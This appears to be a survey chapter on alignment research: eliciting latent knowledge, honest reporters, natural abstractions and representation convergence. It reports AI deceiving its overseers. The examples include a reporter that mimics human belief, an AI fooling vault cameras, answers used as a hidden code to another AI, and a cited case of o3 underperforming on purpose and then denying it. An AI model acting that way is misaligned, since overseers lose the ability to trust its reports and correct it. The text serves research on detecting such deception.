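Even when both sides have the same feature, they can measure it differently. Bobu and colleagues' robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every step, so the ideal demonstration dropped the cup to table height immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which was a poor demonstration by the robot's measure. The robot's estimate of what the person wanted was uncertain after a single demonstration, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

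### Can anyone model the evaluator's beliefs?

Lang and Forré consider the model of the evaluator's beliefs the most precarious part of their proposal. The example shows how much the result depends on this model. Suppose again that the evaluator perceives the damage in C at half strength and rates C at −1.5. A program that assumes full perception infers that damage is worth −2.5, and one that assumes perception at quarter strength infers −10. Errors in the rating also have a larger effect when the evaluator perceives the damage faintly. If the evaluator perceives only 5 percent of it, an error of 0.1 in the rating shifts the inferred value by 2.

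Beliefs that a program computes can have similar errors. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a learned model of the environment estimates the hidden state from the history of observations. The reward model can then distinguish histories that end in the same observation, but mistakes in the environment model distort the features that the reward model learns from.

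A person's ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform once trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Preferring the cliff road makes sense only if the trained car will drive it well. A labeller who overestimates the car's ability could therefore read clips of both routes correctly and still give feedback that leads the car to drive off the cliff.

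Dandekar and colleagues found that human labellers' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. A belief model fitted under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong under another. Since priming can change beliefs, it may be easier to address this kind of error by giving labellers a more accurate idea of what the agent can do. In the researchers' simulations, training usually worked best when the labeller's beliefs were closest to the theoretical ideal, and assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake.

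Bobu and colleagues' confidence measure can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people give corrections, because both make the feedback look inefficient. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the experimenters set. In small environments, the experimenters could then calculate the ambiguity exactly and check whether the method recovers the right values.

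## Getting a model to report what it knows in human terms

An evaluator could rate a model's work correctly by asking it about hidden damage, if the model answered accurately. But people can check a model's answers only in situations they already understand, so it is hard to train a model to answer accurately in other situations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) in a report of the same name for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses in its computation but that people can't observe.

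### The vault and the camera

The report's main example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. The defences are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video a person would approve of.

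Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old recording. Extra cameras would help, but a more capable AI might find a way to fool them all. But to predict the video after the camera has stopped showing the room, the predictor must have computed something about the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" that the video is misleading.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the reporter answered truthfully, the owner could reject a plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

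To train the reporter, people answer the same questions about situations they fully understand. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so any tampering is obvious. Researchers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

The reporter could learn to translate the predictor's internal state into human concepts and answer from the translation. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the *direct translator*. It could instead work out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video, which would make it a *human simulator*.

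| What happens | What the video shows | Translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

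People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters differ only in the last case, which the training data can't include because people would get it wrong. Both therefore have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

This is the same aliasing found in probe labels, and here the two concepts are "what happened" and "what a person would believe happened". The simulator would also bring back the original danger, because the AI's search would again favour plans that fool people.

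Christiano and colleagues judge proposed training methods by the worst case. One of them proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the right information. One such counterexample is enough to reject the method. The counterexamples therefore show that a method might fail, but not how often.

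### Better answers to train on

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training.

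However, a reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks for all 100 flaws. The reporter would then answer correctly in all these cases without translating anything. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as an unknown effect that corrupts a computer's memory.

AI assistants could help people learn more physics and label more cases correctly. But science, even automated science, may not discover everything the predictor learned in training, at least not with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If science falls short, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people could still match all their labels.

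A more radical remedy is to find the model of the world that makes the best predictions and have people reason with it. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond is safe.

### When the model has no "diamond"

Finding out how the parts of a model's world correspond to human concepts is called *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the ELK report, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. The problem is older than the report. The article *Ontology identification* discusses an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make diamonds. It uses diamonds because they are easier to define than human values, but says that specifying how much diamond there is would still likely be difficult.

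Some representations are easy to translate between. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator only has to find the point where the diamond is and check which of the three places contains it. If the predictor's variables describe atoms, the translator also has to recognise a diamond from the arrangement of carbon atoms.

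Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be less neat than this. They worry most about models whose internal workings aren't recognisable as abstractions at all, and note that parts of large language models already look like that.

Such a mismatch matters because the translator and simulator have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which one training produces. A preference for simplicity may favor the translator when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, because the translator only has to locate those concepts in the predictor, while the simulator has to model how people draw conclusions about the world. As the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, the translator grows more complicated and the simulator doesn't, so the same preference may come to favor the simulator. The table illustrates this with invented program lengths.

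| What the predictor's variables describe | Translator, lines of code | Simulator, lines of code | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 50 | 1,000 | Translator |
| Atoms | 800 | 1,000 | Translator |
| Something with no close human equivalent | 5,000 | 1,000 | Simulator |

In the last row, a penalty on complexity would select the wrong reporter.

Favouring speed has a similar weakness. A translator might be able to look up the answer because the predictor has already worked out what happened, while a simulator has to reason from the video. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, reading them could take longer than simulating a person.

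Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive. Some of the reasoning a perfect simulator would have to do is extremely slow, so a carefully chosen training set might make translation faster. Including hard problems isn't enough, though. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters and so give neither an advantage.

### Rewarding signs of translation

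Other remedies use differences between how a translator and a simulator work. The predictor presumably works out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. A translator can therefore answer from early parts of the computation, while a simulator needs the finished video. This suggests penalizing answers that rely on later parts.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect it. At that point in the computation, the predictor has established that a person will see nothing wrong, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can determine either the truth or what a person will believe. Here it would stop early and report that the diamond is safe.

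The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that started from two situations with identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The simulator answers the same way in both situations while the translator distinguishes them, so these proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

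A reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, a number that determines an otherwise arbitrary choice. Suppose a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 5 percent. The reporter could add up the predictor's activations, take the last two digits, and report a theft if they are below 05. Over 1,000 situations with this video, it would report about 50 thefts. If 100 of the situations were thefts, it would identify only about 5 of them, no better than guessing. In training, people are certain of the answers, so the random choice would cause almost no errors.

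Some proposals would instead reward answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers wouldn't help much, but the reporter could use its answers as a code. If nothing in the vault depends on events on the far side of the Moon, answers about the Moon could carry any message to the second AI. ARC notes that excluding irrelevant questions would fix this example. But wherever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details uncertain, including whether anyone tampered with the camera, and answers about those could carry messages too. ARC awarded prizes to these proposals because the counterexample also assumes, pessimistically, that the code is easy to compute.

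Another approach assumes that small changes in the world should cause only small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief carries out a series of thefts, putting a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A translator would answer much as it did on the ninth attempt, while a simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for sudden switches would therefore seem to favour the translator. But if the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the stored state only slightly while reversing the meaning. An honest translation would then have to switch suddenly too.

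### An impossibility theorem

These arguments are informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves a limit on what feedback can achieve. It represents the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

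Here, an answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, some of the referee's honest calls will be wrong. But under some technical conditions, if an AI is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers during training would then also reward honesty.

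The impossibility theorem has four premises:

1. The AI gets a reward whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
3. The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
4. As far as the developers know, training could produce any AI that performs optimally in the training situations.

The first two premises imply that an AI that reports the truth and one that reports what the evaluator will believe both perform optimally in training. The third implies that they will eventually give different answers, and the fourth implies that training may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human. They conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the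 feedback is perfect.

The theorem depends mostly on its fourth premise. In practice, training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and a method that developers knew to favour honesty would violate this premise. The theorem shows that developers would need some reason beyond the training score to expect an honest AI.

A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can predict, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Suppose 2 percent of the training videos contain a particular fake that always fools the evaluator. An AI that recognises the fake can get the reward for those videos only by giving the wrong answer. If the evaluator instead mislabels a random 10 percent of videos, the true answer is still the best guess for each one. Similarly, students in the weak-to-strong experiments could average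 out random errors but copied predictable ones. The theorem applies only to optimal AIs, so a real AI might never learn to exploit a rare mistake.

Both theorems assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The AI's variable for "diamond" then means exactly what people mean by the word, yet training can still produce a simulator, so the basic difficulty doesn't depend on an ontology gap. A gap makes the problem worse because the translator has to be more complicated, which makes simplicity a weaker reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter. The gap also makes honesty harder to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question is about something with no counterpart in the AI's model of the world.

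### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but training could still usually produce an honest AI. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that training on easy questions would be enough in practice.

If developers could read an AI's beliefs directly from its internals, they could reward it for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of such feedback. But a tool for reading beliefs also has to be correct where people can't check it, and probes, which are one such tool, can easily learn the wrong concept. Developers could also penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers. Such penalties would make training favour some optimal reporters over others, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, although ARC has found counterexamples to several.

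Better instruments can make hidden facts checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. Developers can similarly gather new evidence and train on more cases, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the language model how good the oversight is. In deployment, the model has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This shows the model how answers change as oversight improves, which ordinary training doesn't. But if no ideal evaluator takes part in training, the examples would also fit a model that answers as if the best available evaluator were checking.

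A reporter could also refuse to approve anything it can't be sure of. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes two worlds in which all the easy, labelled cases are the same but the correct answer to a hard case differs. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both worlds. The vault's owner would be safe from hidden thefts but would have to reject many good plans.

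*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* provides a testbed for measuring how often a method finds information that a language model has but doesn't volunteer. It cites a real case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and denied it when asked. Doing badly on purpose is a familiar human concept, so success in cases like this wouldn't show that a method can translate unfamiliar concepts.

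### A translation problem or a human bias?

It isn't obvious that translation should be treated as a separate problem. Jenner argues in *How are you dealing with ontology identification* that many plans for safe AI depend on it. If developers somehow obtained a complete description of human values, it would assign a value to each state of the world as people describe it. An AI needs values for states as it describes them:

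AI's value for a state = human value of ( translation of that state into human terms )

Training on human ratings of videos combines the two steps. According to Jenner, it implicitly uses the human simulator's translation, which converts a video into what people think is happening in it.

A commenter replied that the stolen diamond can equally well be described as human bias. On this view, people value the real diamond, but the process that turns their values into ratings is biased towards videos that show a diamond. The same ratings fit both descriptions, so a good enough model of human irrationality would already include the translation. (Lang and Forré also attribute the error to the person in their model of the evaluator's beliefs.) The commenter doubted that the choice of description matters much in practice, because researchers would still have to express the bias in terms of the AI's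 model of the world.

Jenner accepted that the two descriptions are technically equivalent but thought it useful to treat translation separately. If researchers could translate, they could ask the AI what happened instead of modeling human irrationality in detail. Jenner also conceded that this framing may not be the best one for any single problem. Its main advantage is connecting problems that otherwise seem unrelated, such as improving human ratings and detecting deceptive plans inside a model.

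The same commenter also compared ontology identification to the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that no learning method is best for every conceivable problem, but they rarely matter in practice. Jenner agreed that the correct translation might emerge without special effort. But he said researchers can ignore the theorems because they have seen learning methods generalise well many times, and there was no comparable evidence for translation.

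Christiano and colleagues were also unsure how much of the remaining problem is translation, or ontology identification, and put its share at anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. Much of the rest concerns predictors that contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own.

### Interpretations that make every answer true

A reporter that translates the predictor's state may still assign the wrong meanings to the predictor's variables. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which assigns a meaning to each of its words. Training searches for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes people's answers true, and many interpretations may do so.

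Suppose the predictor has a million unrelated variables, each equally likely to be on or off, and people have answered the diamond question in 10 situations. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, so about 980 variables will match the correct pattern by chance. With 30 situations, it is very unlikely that any single variable will match by chance. But there are about 500 billion pairs of variables, and the rule "exactly one of these two is on" will match for about 470 of them. Any of these rules could serve as the meaning of "diamond" in training and then fail on a new case.

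More answers eliminate these rules, but longer rules take their place unless something limits their length. A strict limit could also exclude the correct translation, which may be long if the predictor has no simple equivalent of a diamond.

Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, given enough objects to assign to its words. A reporter could therefore predict what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes those statements true. Its answers would technically be translations, but the owner would learn no more from them than from a human simulator's answers.

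Testing causes and effects can rule out many accidental interpretations. One proposal that won a prize from the Alignment Research Center is to change the predictor's state just enough to change the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and check the other answers. If the reporter's rule for "diamond" is an accidental match, changing its answer to "no" shouldn't make the predictor predict an empty pedestal.

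But causes and effects alone can't always identify the right meaning. If a vault has two identical lamps with identical effects, a reporter could swap their names and pass every test based on causes and effects. A person could correct that mistake by checking which lamp is on, but the video gives them no way to check the perfect fake.

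## Whether human and model concepts can be translated

It is easier to train a model to report what it has learned in human terms if its concepts are already close to human ones. John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how concepts form, expects such similarity to be common. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, capable learners arrive at many of the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Temperature, for example, is useful to anyone predicting a gas's behaviour from a few measurements.

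In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth contrasts this with a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. On that view, a powerful AI's ontology will be fundamentally alien, at least in the places that matter. In an extreme version, the translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the AI. People then couldn't give it instructions it would interpret reliably. Wentworth would consider a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable in such a world, but he sees only about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point.

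Yudkowsky wrote that an AI doesn't think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but his reply to Wentworth is milder. He expects some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find an AI thinking about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in *reflective* concepts, which depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on the mind involved, and an AI without anything like effort might have no such concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

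Another commenter objected that an AI has to represent people's values to predict what they do. To predict students' mistakes in a mathematics problem, for instance, it helps to know the right answer. The commenter added that an AI could represent human values without sharing them. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether developers can reliably direct an AI towards a goal, even if a short translation of that goal exists.

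The two researchers therefore disagree more about whether concepts of value can be translated than about whether concepts such as the electron can. Most of the available evidence comes from images, text and board games, so it bears only indirectly on concepts of value.

### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some concepts can be translated between agents under certain conditions. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity it infers but doesn't observe. Their latents can still differ, because very different theories can lead to the same predictions.

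Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or close to it, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, with both kinds equally likely, and someone tosses it in two batches of 100. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. For someone who knows the kind, the first batch doesn't help to predict the second, so mediation holds. Redundancy also holds, almost exactly, because the heads-heavy coin would produce fewer than 50 heads in less than one in a billion batches. With only one toss per batch, redundancy would fail, because a single toss would leave 0.72 of the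 original 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin.

Bob may never have thought about kinds of coin. His latent could be the number of heads in the first batch, which also satisfies mediation, because the order of the tosses in that batch reveals nothing more about the second. Alice can still translate this number into a kind of coin, since 50 or more heads means the heads-heavy coin. The theorem guarantees that such a rule exists for any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Such a latent must contain all the information that the two batches share. Each batch reveals the kind of coin, so Bob's latent must reveal it too.

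Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing about X₁ from X₂. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from X₂ alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The concept to translate is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

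### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that a natural human concept is a function of the AI's latent, but not that the AI's latent is a function of the human concept. For example, you can't recover Bob's count of 83 heads from "heads-heavy". Each latent determines the other only if both are natural. The theorem is therefore compatible with an AI that has all of our natural concepts and many that we lack.

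Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts. If an AI predicts better than its overseer, the assumption of shared predictions fails where their predictions differ. In the vault example, the predictor can foresee a faked video that the owner doesn't expect. The theorem can still apply to other observations on which the two agree.

Some observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts fully determines some shared quantity, and that quantity accounts for all of the dependence between them. Two single tosses of the coin are correlated but don't meet this requirement. Nobody has shown that "diamond" or "harm" meets it either, and Yudkowsky's reflective concepts seem less likely to meet it.

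Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The translation could also be very long, and training might then favour a reporter that simulates a person.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* extends the idea to many concepts at once. In an example from *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, 36 points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. If two models each organise their latents perfectly by the theory's measure, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case.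 But perfection requires that a single observation reveal every latent that contributes to it, and in the example one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

### Do models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, it holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, because they all approach the statistical structure of the same world. This should happen even if one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in another's.

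One way to compare two models' representations is to list each input's nearest neighbours in both models and compute the share that appears on both lists. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with a model's width, the number of features in its representation, even if the two models have nothing in common. For purely random features, the CKA expected by chance is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the width and n the number of inputs. The table shows chance values for 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours.

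| Width of both models | CKA expected by chance | Neighbour overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

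To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so they no longer match the other's, and recompute the score many times. They count only similarity that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the convergence in CKA and other global measures disappeared. Neighbour lists still agreed significantly between image and text models, but the distances to those neighbours did not. They therefore propose a narrower *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

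Two later papers question how much can be concluded from the contrast between local and global measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for picking the best match across layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

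*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. If any linear conversion is allowed, and the models have at least as many features as there are inputs, one representation can generally be turned into any other, so agreement is almost guaranteed. If distances within the representations must match exactly, models with different widths and tokenizers generally can't agree.

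Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes much of the similarity between models to shared architecture. Chance similarity from the models' width could also have raised both scores.

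Even strong convergence among language models would be weak evidence for natural abstractions, because these models could have learned human concepts from the human writing they train on. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test, since it learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Probes can pick up things that merely accompany a concept, but the result is what Wentworth would expect.

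### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in three steps.

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in its activations along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, using as few non-zero weights as possible.
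2. They collected positions that fit each direction and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves there. They kept the direction only if this student could learn from those positions and do better on others of the same kind. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
3. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated another 27.1 percent of those left.

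Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
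| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25 to 47 percent overall. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once, so the gain is less certain than reported.

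In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later, this made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

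A player could pass this test without learning the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though the researchers think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped distinguish learning from priming. The AI students had such a control, and they learned much more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. However, training on the concept positions also improved their play in random positions, so they didn't learn only the concept.

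It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles they describe have in common. They taught the concepts through examples instead of putting them into words, and AlphaZero was strong enough to provide a good standard for judging the players' answers. An overseer checking whether a plan has caused hidden damage usually has no such standard.

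### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new words for concepts they don't share. Calling a model's feature "sentiment", for example, encourages people to assume it matches their own idea of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve the problem by converging on human concepts, because a system that surpasses people will probably have more concepts that people lack. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) also assumes that human and AI pictures of the world don't align automatically. It proposes an interface in which people define the lasting things in a scene and the AI infers the events that involve them.

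In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example used the word to request a kind of answer, then supplied an answer with the intended property, such as being a single sentence long. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. They checked its description or synonym by substituting it for the new word and measuring whether the behaviour stayed the same.

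In the table, 0 percent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 percent is that of the training examples.

| Intended property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
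| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

In most cases, the model's descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, even though it had never trained on descriptions of these words. But the check only shows that a description causes the right behaviour in a model. For example, one synonym Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a *machine-only synonym*, because "lack" makes the models' answers shorter but wouldn't mean "brief" to a person.

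Even a readable description can be misleading. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, with missing words and truncated sentences. An instruction to answer incoherently would probably also produce wrong answers, so the description could pass the check without distinguishing wrong answers from garbled ones. A better check would include cases where the two meanings call for different behaviour.

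These experiments mostly taught the model concepts that people already had, so people could judge the descriptions. One exception was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. The model learned this word together with words for short answers and answers containing numbers, and could combine them. Giving the model a few examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the concept. This concept is closer to a machine's own, but people can measure it only by running the stronger model.

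### Contradictions that point to a missing concept

People may also notice that they lack a concept when the ones they have don't fit together. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who travels towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both poles, which the flat-Earther can't explain without the concept of depth.

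To detect such cases, the researchers train one model to predict an outcome using only known human concepts. They also extract features from a larger model's activations without human labels. They then compare two known concepts with each other and with one of these features, giving more weight to differences that affect the predicted outcome. If Z is the similarity between the known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the feature, there is *frustration* when

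sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂).

The strength of the frustration is the size of S₁ · S₂. Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.3, and their similarities to depth are −0.5 and −0.6. The product is +0.30, which has the opposite sign to −0.3, so the frustration is 0.30. The feature relates the two known concepts in a way that their direct relationship wouldn't suggest. This isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another.

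In 50 simulations of each world, frustration was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.0054). An ordinary similarity measure that ignored the outcome didn't differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118). In further simulations, frustration reduced the accuracy of the model that used only known concepts. An unrestricted model was as accurate under frustration as when the hidden concepts reinforced the known ones.

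Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the missing concept. The other was distinguishing gulls from terns by their white upper parts and gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two. The p-value was 0.0488 each time, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it probably overstates the evidence because the ten training runs behind it shared most of their data.

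In these tests, success meant the score fell when the researchers restored a concept they had deliberately left out. Starting with a high score and working out which unknown concept is missing would be harder. The main comparison also didn't test adding a third concept unrelated to the contradiction, so some of the fall might come from adding any useful concept. A person could therefore reduce the score without understanding what was missing.

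The method can also fail to detect missing concepts. On the simulated flat Earth, depth is unrelated to either polar distance, so it causes no frustration even though the traveller needs it to find something underground. A low score therefore doesn't show that people have all the concepts they need.
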